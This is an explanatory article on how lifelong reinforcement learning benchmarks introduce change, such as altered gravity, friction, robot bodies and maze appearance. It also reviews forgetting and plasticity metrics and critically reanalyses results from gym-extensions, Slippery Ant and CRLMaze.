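# How lifelong reinforcement learning benchmarks create change, and what artificial change costs

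## What a lifelong reinforcement learning benchmark has to provide

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Lifelong reinforcement learning concerns agents that have to keep learning, because the world around them changes or because it contains more than they can ever learn. Researchers compare methods on benchmarks, which are shared simulated environments with agreed rules for scoring. Unlike an ordinary benchmark, whose world can stay the same throughout, a lifelong benchmark has to supply change, and most do so by altering a simulator built for another purpose.

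### States, actions and rewards

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to make an ant-like robot walk in a physics simulator. At each time step, the agent receives the state, which describes how the robot's body is positioned and moving. It then chooses an action, which is the torque to apply at each of eight joints. The simulator computes the next state and a reward, which depends on the distance covered and the size of the action. The agent chooses actions using its policy, which gives the probability of each action in every state. The agent's experience is divided into episodes, each of which starts from a standard state and ends after 1,000 steps, or sooner if the ant jumps too high.

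The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probability p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the present state and action are enough to predict what comes next, so the earlier history adds nothing. The agent tries to maximize its expected return:

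G = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives a hundred steps later counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one. Continuing problems run on without episodes. Every finite Markov decision process has at least one fixed policy that is optimal, and an agent that has found one cannot improve its policy by learning more.

Often the agent cannot see the whole state, a condition called partial observability. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) trained a neural network to play video games from screen images and pointed out that a single screen is never enough to understand the situation. For example, a still image of a ball does not show which way it is moving. The network therefore received the last four frames. Partial observability is closely tied to change.

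### A world that changes

The field's best-known successes were trained before they were put to use. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the 1990s, and AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, both played their matches with learning switched off. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this pattern "train-then-fix" and argue against it for systems that still receive a reward signal while in use. They adopt the definition David Abel and colleagues proposed in 2023, under which a problem is one of continual reinforcement learning if the best agents never stop learning.

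"Best" here means best among the agents that a given learning rule and set of policies allow, so the same environment can be a lifelong problem for a small network and an ordinary one for a large network. Checkers, for example, is not a lifelong problem for a program that has solved it. Under the big world hypothesis, the real world always exceeds what any agent can represent, which would make nearly every practical problem lifelong. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* that authors who write "lifelong" tend to stress quick adaptation, while those who write "continual" tend to stress remembering. They treat the two words as synonyms, and the difference in usage is too inconsistent to rely on.

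A changing environment can be written as M(z), a Markov decision process with a setting z. The setting might be the friction of the floor, the color of a maze's walls, or which of ten games is running. For each value of z, M(z) is an ordinary stationary process with its own transition probabilities and rewards. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) defines a task as one such process. If z changes over time, the environment is non-stationary, which means that the same action in the same state no longer has the same consequences. If z stays constant for a while and then jumps, the agent faces a sequence of tasks, and each jump is a task boundary. If z drifts, one can limit the speed of change by requiring that the rewards and transition probabilities never move by more than some constant C times the time elapsed. Some such restriction is necessary,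 because a world that changed arbitrarily would give the agent no consistent signal to learn from.

Khetarpal and colleagues also classify change by what causes it. Passive change, more commonly called exogenous, happens regardless of what the agent does, while active, or endogenous, change depends on the agent's actions. Seasons and aging hardware are exogenous to a deployed system. Behdin and colleagues give the example of a recommendation system that causes endogenous change by repeatedly suggesting one kind of film, which shifts its users' tastes.

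### A hidden schedule is something the agent cannot see

Whether M(z) changes at all depends on what counts as the state. Suppose the reward in a corridor alternates forever between the two ends, starting at the left and switching every 1,000 steps. For an agent that sees only its own position, the reward for standing at the left end changes over time. If the agent also sees a clock, the simulator is the same, but the reward is now a fixed function of the state, which consists of position and time. One fixed policy is then optimal, which is to walk left in odd-numbered periods and right in even-numbered ones.

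The argument generalizes if we replace the state s with the pair (s, t), where t is the time. Each transition moves t forward by one and draws the next s from the probabilities given by z(t). The rule that leads from one pair to the next never changes, because t is now part of the state. An agent that sees s but not t is therefore in a stationary but partially observable world. Khetarpal and colleagues state this equivalence for any process whose transitions or rewards vary with time, and add the converse, that any partially observable process can be described as a non-stationary one.

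An experimenter who shows the agent the current value of z may remove the non-stationarity without changing the simulator. Memory may also remove the need for further learning. In the corridor, the agent could remember where it last found the reward, and a fixed policy that uses this memory would lose only a few steps at each switch. Change can also appear without anyone editing the simulator, as long as the world contains something the agent does not observe, such as the policies of other players. While those policies stay fixed, the players' behavior averages into the transition probabilities and the agent faces an ordinary stationary problem, but the probabilities change if the players learn.

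The equivalence does not make such problems easier. Khetarpal and colleagues concede that an arbitrary schedule, treated as a hidden variable, can require the agent to take account of a history of unlimited length. But the equivalence does rule out a sharp line between "real" change and ignorance. Whether something counts as change depends on what the agent can observe, and a benchmark's design determines that as well as the world the agent acts in.

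### Forgetting, transfer and plasticity

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when training on later tasks makes an agent lose skill on earlier ones. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) explain in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* that training on task B changes the weights that mattered for task A, and nothing in the training signal for B prevents this. When they trained a standard agent on ten Atari games in turn, returning to each several times, it never learned to play more than one. The problem disappears when the data from all the tasks are mixed together, because the weights can settle on values that suit every task. This is why the score of an agent trained on all the tasks at once, called the multi-task reference, often serves as an upper bound.

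Transfer is the effect of learning one task on another. Forward transfer occurs when earlier training helps or hinders a later task. Backward transfer occurs when later training changes the score on an earlier task, and forgetting is the negative case, where that score falls.

Loss of plasticity, unlike forgetting, makes a network worse at learning anything new. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combine the many existing definitions into one. They compare two networks trained on the latest task in a series, one that has been through the earlier tasks and one freshly initialized. The plasticity lost is the amount by which the first network's error exceeds the second's.

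Dohare and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a long series of image classification tasks, each a choice between two kinds of object. Their networks got up to 88% right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a linear model, or worse. Their experiment with a walking ant is more instructive for benchmarks. When they changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, a standard agent did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. But they also ran the ant for 50 million steps with constant friction. Performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode. An agent's data changes as its behavior does, so there is some non-stationarity even when the environment is fixed. A drop in performance on a benchmark that changes the friction therefore does not, by itself, show that those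 changes caused the drop.

### Keeping score

Most lifelong benchmarks summarize a run with a table of scores. Write a(i, j) for the score on task j after the agent has finished training on task i, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let T be the number of tasks. Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Coordination As a Realistic Scenario for Lifelong Learning*, compute three numbers from it. The average score after task t covers the tasks met so far:

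A(t) = [a(t, 1) + a(t, 2) + … + a(t, t)] / t

Forgetting on an earlier task j is the best score the agent ever had on it before, minus the score now, and the overall figure is the mean over all earlier tasks:

f(t, j) = max[a(1, j), …, a(t−1, j)] − a(t, j)

F(t) = [f(t, 1) + … + f(t, t−1)] / (t−1)

The average future score covers the tasks still to come:

FT(t) = [a(t, t+1) + … + a(t, T)] / (T−t)

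An invented run with three tasks shows how they work.

| After training on | Score on task 1 | Score on task 2 | Score on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Task 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Task 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

At the end, the average score is (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.7) / 3, or about 0.57. The agent has dropped from 0.8 to 0.4 on task 1 and from 0.9 to 0.6 on task 2, so forgetting averages 0.35. After task 1, the average future score is 0.2. Falling scores down a column show forgetting. The diagonal shows how well the agent learned each task right after training on it. If the tasks are equally hard, falling scores along the diagonal over a long sequence suggest a loss of plasticity.

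Nekoei and colleagues also call the future score forward transfer, but it subtracts no baseline, so a sequence that ends with easy tasks yields a high value even if earlier training contributed nothing. Pan and colleagues describe a stricter measure that several benchmark suites use. It takes the agent's average score during its training on a task, subtracts the average of an agent trained only on that task, and divides by the gap between the second average and the maximum score. If the two averages are 0.6 and 0.5 and the maximum is 1, transfer is 0.1 / 0.5, or 0.2. Pan and colleagues warn against confusing the variants of forward transfer. Forgetting also has variants, since some benchmarks compare the final score with the score right after training on the task and others with the best score so far. Forgetting figures from different benchmarks may therefore not be comparable.

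All of these formulas also assume numbered tasks and an experimenter who can go back and test the agent on an old one. Where change is gradual or depends on what the agent did, the experimenter cannot fill in the table. The only measure left is the reward collected over the agent's lifetime, which, as Khetarpal and colleagues note, does not show whether the agent reused what it had learned. Artificial task sequences therefore have the advantage that their results are easy to interpret.

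### The standard methods

A few learning methods recur in almost every benchmark. Mnih and colleagues introduced one of them, the deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the return that would follow each available action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. DQN depends on experience replay, in which the agent stores past transitions in a buffer and trains on random samples from it. This smooths out abrupt shifts in the data. In a lifelong setting, the buffer can also serve as a memory of old tasks, though the original one held only the latest million frames.

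Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, adjusts the policy directly. Its clipped objective, introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), removes the incentive to move an action's probability far from its previous value in a single update. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) presented SAC, which maximizes both reward and the randomness of the agent's actions. None of the three algorithms was designed for lifelong learning.

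Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, was. While the network learns task B, Kirkpatrick and colleagues add a penalty for moving weights that mattered to task A:

loss = loss on B + (λ/2) · Σ kᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢᴬ)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢᴬ is its value at the end of task A, and λ sets how much the old task counts. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value like a spring, and the stiffness kᵢ is an estimate of how much weight i mattered (technically, an entry of the Fisher information matrix). The method computes new penalty terms at every task switch, so it requires a signal that the task has changed. In the Atari experiment the agent inferred which game it was playing, and giving it the true label brought only a modest improvement. But the ten Atari games look very different from one another, and an unannounced change in gravity would be harder to detect.

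Other methods protect plasticity. A hard reset gives some layers of the network fresh random weights. A soft reset mixes old and fresh weights in the proportion α to 1 − α, and a badly chosen α either fails to restore plasticity or wipes out what the agent knew. Continual backpropagation, from Dohare and colleagues, reinitializes only a small share of little-used units at a time. Regularization is gentler than these. L2 regularization penalizes large weights, and a variant pulls weights toward their starting values. Klein and colleagues reviewed more than 50 remedies and found that general-purpose regularization often does better than methods designed specifically for plasticity loss.

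### The complaint against artificial change

What should an environment for such agents look like? Khetarpal, Chandar and colleagues (2018), in *Environments for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, made four recommendations:

- The testbed should offer tasks of graded difficulty, in which the harder ones require the agent to combine skills from the easier ones.
- Experimenters should be able to add and remove objects easily, so that the agent's world can grow.
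- The tasks should demand both short-term and long-term planning.
- Earlier tasks should return as the agent moves on, to test for forgetting.

Change does not have to arise naturally to meet any of the four requirements. Two of them would give the experimenter more control, and the paper criticizes House3D, a simulator of furnished houses, because experimenters cannot add obstacles to make a chosen layout harder.

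In their 2020 survey, Khetarpal and colleagues warned that experiments in continual reinforcement learning might be biased, because much of the work relied on hand-engineered versions of standard environments and researchers often designed tasks to suit the question they were asking. They called for benchmarks that can produce many kinds of non-stationarity and let researchers control its degree and nature. Their evidence for the bias was thin, with only one example: agents had memorized sequences of actions in Atari games because the games were deterministic. That is a flaw of the original simulator, not something researchers introduced by editing it. The suspicion was reasonable, but in 2020 nobody had measured the bias.

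A year later, Nekoei and colleagues stated the suspicion as an explicit criticism. They reviewed variations on standard control tasks with altered gravity, bodies or goals; RoboSumo, in which robots of different builds wrestle; and CRLMaze, a maze whose lighting, textures and objects vary. They called these interesting but objected that the benchmarks "still need synthetic modifications to either the environment or the agent". A synthetic modification here is a change that the experimenter makes to the environment or the agent's body to create non-stationarity. They made this criticism while introducing their own benchmark, Lifelong Hanabi, in which the agent plays a cooperative card game with one partner after another. They claimed that it is hard for current methods, that the relation between its tasks is easy to measure, and that it extends to long sequences without synthetic modifications.

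The complaint was still current in 2026, when Behdin and colleagues described the field's benchmarks as existing ones with non-stationarity added. Yet they also advised engineers to perturb rewards and skew observations before deploying a system, reasoning that a system that cannot cope with synthetic change will struggle with real change. That seems right, but success under artificial change may mean only that the agent has learned to handle the particular changes someone thought of.

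"Synthetic" is therefore too blunt a word to sort benchmarks by, because every simulator is artificial and someone chose every partner, maze and opponent in it. Five narrower questions do the sorting better:

1. What changes: the rewards, the dynamics, the observations, the agent's body, or the other players?
2. Who decides when it changes? It may be a schedule the experimenter wrote, a random generator, or another learning agent.
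3. Is the agent told? A label or a signal at the task boundary can turn a changing world into a stationary one, and some methods cannot run without it.
4. Do the agent's own actions affect the change, or would it have come anyway?
5. How does one add more change? If each new task costs a researcher a day of design, the sequence will be short, and an agent that would have failed on the hundredth task may look perfectly healthy on the tenth.

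## Changing gravity, friction and the robot's body

The easiest way to add change is to edit a number in a physics simulator. Most of the experiments below use MuJoCo, which reads a robot's description from a text file. The file lists the robot's rigid parts with their sizes and masses, the joints and motors that move them, and the friction of each surface. Another setting gives the strength of gravity. In the notation M(z), z is one of these entries. Doubling the friction changes the transition probabilities but not the list of states and actions, so the same neural network can keep controlling the robot.

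*NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit that automates such edits. At each time step, a scheduler determines whether a parameter changes, and an update function determines how. In the paper's example, a pole balanced on a cart gets heavier by 0.1 at every step, while gravity randomly rises or falls every three steps. The user also chooses what the agent finds out: nothing, the fact that something changed, the size of the change, or a copy of the current simulator to plan with.

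### Fifty variants of a few robots

An earlier collection, gym-extensions, shows what such edits do to an ordinary learning method. Henderson, Chang and colleagues (2017), in *Benchmark Environments for Multitask Learning in Continuous Domains*, released it because researchers working on simulated robots were each using their own variants, which made methods hard to compare. It contains over 50 variants in 12 groups. Most modify four running robots from OpenAI Gym, a standard library of environments: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, HalfCheetah (a flat runner with a front and a back leg) and Humanoid. The main edits are these:

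- Gravity takes five values, from half to one and a half times Earth's.
- One body part at a time, such as the foot or the torso, has its mass and width multiplied by 0.75 or 1.25.
- A wall stands between 1.8 and 3.8 meters ahead of the runner, which gets a ten-beam distance sensor.
- In two robot-arm tasks, the goal or the ball starts in a random place.

The collection also includes a humanoid that must both stand up and run, and a set of flat maps to navigate.

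Henderson and colleagues' baseline was trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO that limits how far each update can move the policy. For each group, they trained one policy on the variants in turn, for 1,000 iterations each, or 500 in the body-part groups. They tested the policy for 20 episodes on each variant right after training on it, then tested the final policy on all the variants again. The group averages follow.

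| Robot and edit | Right after training | At the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, gravity | 2,604 | 991 | −62% |
| Walker2d, gravity | 3,852 | 3,480 | −10% |
| HalfCheetah, gravity | 2,401 | 2,196 | −9% |
| Humanoid, gravity | 326 | 314 | −4% |
| Hopper, body parts | 1,695 | 1,662 | −2% |
| Walker2d, body parts | 1,836 | 2,685 | +46% |
| HalfCheetah, body parts | 1,872 | 2,347 | +25% |
| Humanoid, body parts | 371 | 427 | +15% |

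Across the same five gravity settings, Hopper lost most of its skill and Walker2d lost very little. Henderson and colleagues attribute the difference to stability, since altered physics upsets a one-legged hopper far more than a robot with a steadier build. Two tasks are therefore close when a way of moving that works at one setting still works at the next, which depends on the robot as well as on the gravity setting. Walker2d's loss came entirely from half gravity, the setting furthest from the last one it trained on, where its score fell from 3,485 to 1,366. Its average over the other four settings rose slightly.

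Humanoid's small loss means little, because TRPO never learned to run well with it. A robot with no skill has none to forget.

### When practice hides forgetting

The gains in the body-part groups look like backward transfer, but they also reflect extra practice. HalfCheetah's score right after training rose with every new body, from 899 on the first to 2,620 on the eighth. The final policy scored 2,003 on the first body, but by then it had trained for 4,000 iterations, compared with 500 when it scored 899. Separating transfer from practice would require a comparison with a policy trained for 4,000 iterations on the first body alone.

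The evidence for forward transfer has the same problem. The final policy on Walker2d averaged 3,480 across the gravity settings, while policies trained from scratch on a single setting averaged 2,635. Henderson and colleagues count this as forward transfer, but the final policy had trained for five times as long as each of the others.

Averages can also hide forgetting. Walker2d's average score rose 46% across its altered bodies, but its score with enlarged thighs fell from 2,757 to 893. Hopper's final scores are steadily lower for earlier tasks in the gravity group. In the body-part group they go up and down and the average barely changes, although Henderson and colleagues report a steady decline in both groups.

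The final score printed for Hopper at half gravity, 1,495.93, is almost certainly a copying error. It is identical to HalfCheetah's, down to the standard deviation, and it fits HalfCheetah's group average but not Hopper's. Hopper's average implies a score of about 259. With that value, Hopper's final scores from the first setting to the last are 259, 414, 669, 923 and 2,691, which matches the steady decline described in the text. Using the printed figure would understate the forgetting. The standard deviations measure variation across the 20 test episodes, so they do not show how much a second training run would differ.

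The wall tasks show that an edit can make a task too hard to be useful. Hopper learned to run on open ground, scoring 2,882, and then trained with a wall in its path. It never learned to jump the wall, and by the end its score on open ground had fallen to 748. On the navigation maps, TRPO never found the goal, so that part of the baseline can't be used to measure forgetting or transfer.

Researchers still use the HalfCheetah variants, though not always in sequence. In *Efficient Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Cross-Task Policy Guidance*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained on all five gravity settings together and, separately, on all eight bodies. A version of SAC that receives a task label averaged about 9,200 across the gravity settings and 9,000 across the bodies. These scores are not a strict multi-task reference for the 2017 baseline, because the learning method and the amount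 of training differ, but they suggest that TRPO's runners, at around 2,400, were still far from mastering any of the tasks. He, Li and colleagues also remark that the eight bodies differ little in difficulty, which left their method less room to help than a more varied set of robot-arm tasks did.

### Slippery Ant

A sequence of five or eight variants is too short to reveal a slow loss of plasticity. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) introduced a longer test, Slippery Ant, in the PyBullet simulator. This is the walking ant with changing friction from the previous section, which Dohare and colleagues later ran in OpenAI Gym's version of the task. They drew a new friction coefficient between 0.02 and 2.00 at the first episode boundary after every 2 million steps. They drew it uniformly on a logarithmic scale, so half of the values fall below 0.2. The agent received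 no signal that the friction had changed.

Some floors are harder to walk on than others, but Dohare and colleagues drew them at random and averaged 100 runs, so a steady decline over many changes is unlikely to come from the tasks getting harder. In gym-extensions, by contrast, the order is fixed and gravity always rises from the first task to the last, which mixes the effects of order and difficulty.

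Part of standard PPO's failure came from its optimizer, Adam, which turns gradients into weight updates. Adam divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. With the usual settings, the second average changes much more slowly, so a sudden large gradient produces a very large update. Making both averages change at the same speed helped considerably, but performance still declined after the first two changes. L2 regularization prevented the decline only when it was strong, but strong regularization kept the ant from learning more than a mediocre walk. Continual backpropagation with light L2 regularization performed best. Its score dropped at each change in friction and then recovered.

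Dohare and colleagues report that when they held friction constant, all four methods performed similarly to how they had in Slippery Ant, so long training alone was enough to separate the good methods from the bad. Slippery Ant does show whether an agent can readjust after a change, but it does not measure forgetting, because it never retests the agent at an earlier friction level.

Slippery Ant has become a common test for new remedies. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) and *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both keep the original interval of 2 million steps between friction changes. McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026), in *Calibrated Partial Resets*, lengthened the test to 400 million steps, changed the friction every 20 million, and added a humanoid version. Their method regularly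 moves the weights of each unit in the network a small part of the way back toward fresh random values, and moves them further for units that contribute less.

They counted a run as collapsed if its return fell at least 8,000 below an earlier peak and stayed down for 4 million steps. None of their method's 15 runs collapsed, while plain Adam ended with an average return below zero. When the required drop was lowered to 4,000, their method was still the only one without a collapse, but when it was raised to 10,000, two rival methods also had none. Collecting more experience before each update delayed Adam's collapse, so the result depends on the training setup as well as on the friction.

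McCutcheon and colleagues also note that their version of Slippery Ant runs in a different simulator, Brax, which gives different rewards and dynamics. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable, even though the friction range is the same.

### Change that follows a formula

Friction in Slippery Ant changes abruptly and without warning, but many real conditions change gradually. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity*, Xie, Harrison and Finn (2020) built environments in which a hidden parameter changes slightly from episode i to episode i + 1 according to a fixed rule.

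| Environment | What changes | Rule | Episodes per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching with a robot arm | Position of the goal | 0.5 radians per episode around a circle | about 13 |
| HalfCheetah | Target speed | 1.5 + 1.5 sin(0.5i) | about 13 |
| HalfCheetah with wind | Wind force, in addition to target speed | 10 + 10 sin(0.2i) | about 31 |
| Minitaur, a four-legged robot | Body mass | 1.0 + 0.75 sin(0.3i) | about 21 |

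A fifth environment never resets. The agent collects food pellets on a plane while the wind and the strength of its own movements change every 100 steps.

Xie and colleagues' method, LILAC, compresses each finished episode into a short code that describes the conditions. A network with memory predicts the next episode's code, and an SAC policy receives the prediction along with the state. LILAC earned higher and steadier returns than SAC and PPO in every environment, over three runs each. SAC and PPO settled on an average behavior that suited no particular episode. In the reaching task, LILAC did about equally well whether the goal moved 0.2 or 0.8 radians between episodes.

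This is good evidence that predicting change can work better than adapting to it afterward. But a perfect sine wave is much more regular than changes in the weather or a robot's payload. An agent with memory can stop learning once it has learned the pattern, as in the corridor with alternating rewards. Xie and colleagues acknowledge a different limitation, that the parameters change only between episodes, which may be unrealistic.

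*Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) uses a less regular drift, setting the robot's body mass every ten episodes from a noisy sine function. The noise makes the next value harder to predict, although the mass still roughly follows the sine wave.

### Missing legs and speed limits

A more drastic edit removes part of the robot. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues deleted HalfCheetah's front or back leg from the MuJoCo file and later restored it. The robot went through eight stages of 1 million steps each, switching among the intact body and the two damaged ones. An ant lost its two front or two back legs on the same schedule. The agent knew when each change happened. Deleting a leg also removes its sensor readings, so the agent may also be able to tell from the state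 which body it has. A milder edit keeps the legs but cuts their power, as in the walking test that accompanied RoboSumo.

The robots also had to stay under a speed limit, and the total cost counts violations. Coursey and colleagues measured forgetting as the drop in reward between leaving a body and returning to it, divided by how much the agent had improved in training. These are the HalfCheetah results for four of the eight methods they tested:

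| Method | Final reward | Forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 |
| CPO, a method that enforces safety limits | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 |
| Safe EWC, which also subtracts violations from the reward | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 |

*On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025), an earlier study, reported that PPO with EWC forgets less than CPO but heavily violates the safety limit. The larger study supports both findings, but in it plain PPO forgets no more than PPO with EWC, so EWC cannot be credited with the lower forgetting relative to CPO on this benchmark. Safe EWC reduced both forgetting and violations but earned about a fifth less reward than PPO.

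On the ant, forgetting was close to zero for most methods (0.022 for plain PPO). Coursey and colleagues explain that most agents approached their best performance only near the end of the sequence. An ant that is still learning to walk can return to an old body and do better than before, even if it has forgotten something specific to that body. As with gym-extensions, a forgetting score is hard to interpret unless the agent masters each task before the next one starts.

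### What a change of one number can test

The greatest advantage of these edits is that the experimenter can switch them off without changing anything else, as Dohare and colleagues did with friction. New variants take almost no effort to make, so a sequence can be as long as the available computing power allows. The changes also resemble ones real robots face, such as worn joints, heavier loads and wet floors.

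Experimenters know how the tasks differ physically, for example that one gravity is twice another, but results from Hopper and Walker2d show that these differences do not predict how much a robot will forget.

Adding more variants also adds little variety. After 20 random draws from Slippery Ant's range, the next friction will differ from the nearest earlier one by only about 12% on average. The ant may have to adjust its walk repeatedly, but it never has to learn to climb or carry anything. PPO's decline on this benchmark shows that its network lost the ability to learn, but not that the task requires endless learning. A robot that could judge the friction from how its feet slip might manage the whole range with one fixed policy.

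Benchmark designers also have to choose the range of values. Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Non-stationary Dynamics with Evidential Proximal Policy Optimization*, designed their own tests because they found no widely adopted benchmark. They used 15 friction levels from 0.5 to 4.0 and left out values beyond this range because the tasks became infeasible or yielded little reward. That is sensible for comparing methods, but it guarantees that the robot never meets a floor it cannot handle. About 70% of the friction values that Slippery Ant draws are below 0.5, so a method that copes with the floors in one of these benchmarks may not have been tested on anything like those in the other.

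## Changing how a maze looks: CRLMaze

CRLMaze changes what an agent sees but keeps the goal and the physics the same. Unlike a change in gravity or friction, this doesn't alter what the agent's actions do. Lomonaco, Culurciello and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Continual Reinforcement Learning in 3D Non-stationary Environments* because they wanted a single task in a changing 3D world instead of a series of separate tasks. They also considered earlier tests too mild, including one in which the only change was that a pellet fell 5% faster.

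### One task, twelve maps

The maze runs on ViZDoom, a research platform that Kempka, Wydmuch and colleagues (2016) built from the shooter game Doom so that programs could learn to play it from the screen image. The platform can draw nearly 7,000 low-resolution frames per second on one processor core, about 200 times the game's normal speed, and researchers can supply their own maps and rules.

In CRLMaze, the agent earns 100 points for each brick column it picks up and loses 200 for each flaming lantern it touches. An episode starts with 75 columns and 50 lanterns, and new ones keep appearing. Moving forward also earns 0.7 points, to encourage exploration. Every four ticks of the game clock, the agent chooses to turn left, turn right or go forward. It has no memory, so it decides from the current image alone. An episode lasts 1,000 ticks, or about half a minute at normal speed.

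There are four scenarios:

- In Light, the brightness changes, and so does the distance at which everything fades to black.
- In Texture, the walls get new patterns.
- In Object, the things to collect and avoid get new shapes and colors.
- In All, the lighting, walls and objects change together.

In each scenario, the agent trains on three maps, M1, M2 and M3, in that order, with abrupt switches between them. Training lasts 300 episodes per map in Light and Texture and 500 in Object and All. In principle, one fixed policy could do well on all three maps, because the task is always to collect one kind of object and avoid the other. An agent could therefore learn M3 without forgetting M1.

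### Four ways to handle a switch

All the agents learn with A2C (advantage actor-critic), which makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the network expected. Lomonaco and colleagues compared four strategies:

- The naive agent simply keeps training.
- The second agent knows when the map changes and applies elastic weight consolidation (EWC) at each switch.
- The third applies EWC at fixed times, whatever happens in the maze.
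- The fourth applies EWC when its reward suddenly drops.

The fourth strategy is the paper's own proposal. The agent keeps two moving averages of its reward per episode, a short one over the last 6 episodes and a long one over the last 50. The strength λ of the EWC penalty follows from the difference between them:

λ = α if (short average − long average) ≤ η

λ = 0 otherwise

The threshold η is negative, set at −60 in Object. Suppose an agent has been earning 900 points per episode and earns 300 in its first episode on a new map. The short average falls to 800 and the long one to 888, a difference of −88. This is below the threshold, so the penalty switches on after a single episode.

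The agent can't wait for the reward to drop before measuring which weights mattered on the old map, because by then it is already on the new one. It therefore measures their importance at regular intervals, every 100 episodes in most scenarios, and the penalty uses the latest measurement. After 50 episodes on the new map, both averages contain only rewards from that map, so the penalty is off and no longer protects those weights for the remaining 250 or 450 episodes, unless the reward drops again.

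### How the average conceals a collapse

After each map, Lomonaco and colleagues tested the agent for 100 episodes on each of the three maps. These are the naive agent's scores in Object, averaged over ten runs:

| After training on | Score on M1 | Score on M2 | Score on M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 930 | −974 | −1,005 |
| M2 | 962 | 1,045 | −988 |
| M3 | −758 | −214 | 1,013 |

They summarized each such table with the A metric from Díaz-Rodríguez, Filliat and colleagues (2018), in *Don't forget, there is more than forgetting*. It is the average of the diagonal and everything below it, which covers every test on a map that the agent had already trained on:

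A = (930 + 962 + 1,045 − 758 − 214 + 1,013) / 6 ≈ 496

The result looks respectable even though the agent's score on M1 fell from 930 to −758. The average score defined in the first section, which uses only the bottom row, is about 14. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues included the earlier rows to reflect performance throughout the agent's life. But half of the six entries are scores on the map the agent has just practiced, and these can be high even if it forgets everything else.

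Many scores on unfamiliar maps are almost exactly −1,000, in some cases with no variation across ten runs. The rewards described in the paper do not explain this. A penalty of one point per tick would, because an agent that collected nothing in 1,000 ticks would then score −1,000. If so, these agents were collecting nothing rather than collecting the wrong objects.

### Known and detected switches

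The A metric for each strategy and scenario was as follows:

| Scenario | Naive | EWC at known switches | EWC at fixed times | EWC triggered by reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 124 | 182 | 217 | 132 |
| Texture | 500 | 574 | 487 | 576 |
| Object | 497 | 793 | 464 | 691 |
| All | 326 | 464 | 276 | 400 |
| Average | 362 | 503 | 361 | 449 |

Lomonaco and colleagues conclude that the agent with the trigger comes reasonably close to the agent with known switches, about 50 points behind, without needing to be told about the switches. However, individual runs differed widely. At the end of Object, the agent with known switches scored 254 on M1 and the agent with the trigger scored 54, with standard deviations of 540 and 679 across the ten runs. A difference of 200 points could easily be due to chance. The ± values in the paper's overall averages, 503 ± 220 and 449 ± 211, measure variation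 among the four scenarios, not among runs.

A bigger problem is that the EWC agents were ahead before the first switch, when there was no earlier map for EWC to protect. Right after training on M1, the naive agent averaged 792 points on it across the four scenarios, while the agent with known switches averaged 1,106. This is probably because Lomonaco and colleagues chose the learning rate, the size of each weight update, separately for each strategy to maximize A. The naive agent's learning rate was a third lower than the other agents' in Light and less than half of theirs in the other scenarios. The lead on M1 alone accounts for more than a third of the difference in A between the naive agent and the agent with known switches.

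The published scores also make it possible to measure forgetting separately. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues define backward transfer as the average change in an old map's score since the agent finished training on it, taken after each later map. Leaving out their final rescaling to values between 0 and 1, it gives the following averages over the four scenarios:

| Strategy | M1, right after training | All three maps, at the end | Backward transfer |
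|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 792 | 155 | −1,131 |
| EWC at known switches | 1,106 | 202 | −1,081 |
| EWC at fixed times | 888 | 148 | −1,153 |
| EWC triggered by reward | 1,066 | 173 | −1,227 |

Every strategy lost more than 1,000 points on old maps, and the agent with the trigger lost slightly more than the naive one. This is partly because agents with higher initial scores have more points to lose, but the final scores are also close together, so most of the advantage in A had disappeared by the end of training. CRLMaze therefore provides good evidence that these agents forget, but the evidence that any of the three EWC strategies prevents it is weak.

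CRLMaze is also an easy test of detection. For the agent with the trigger, the smallest average drop from one map to the next was 269 points, in Texture, where the threshold was 50. All the other drops exceeded 600. Even the fixed-time agent benefited from the schedule, because it consolidated every 100 episodes and the map changed after 300 or 500, so it always consolidated exactly at the switch.

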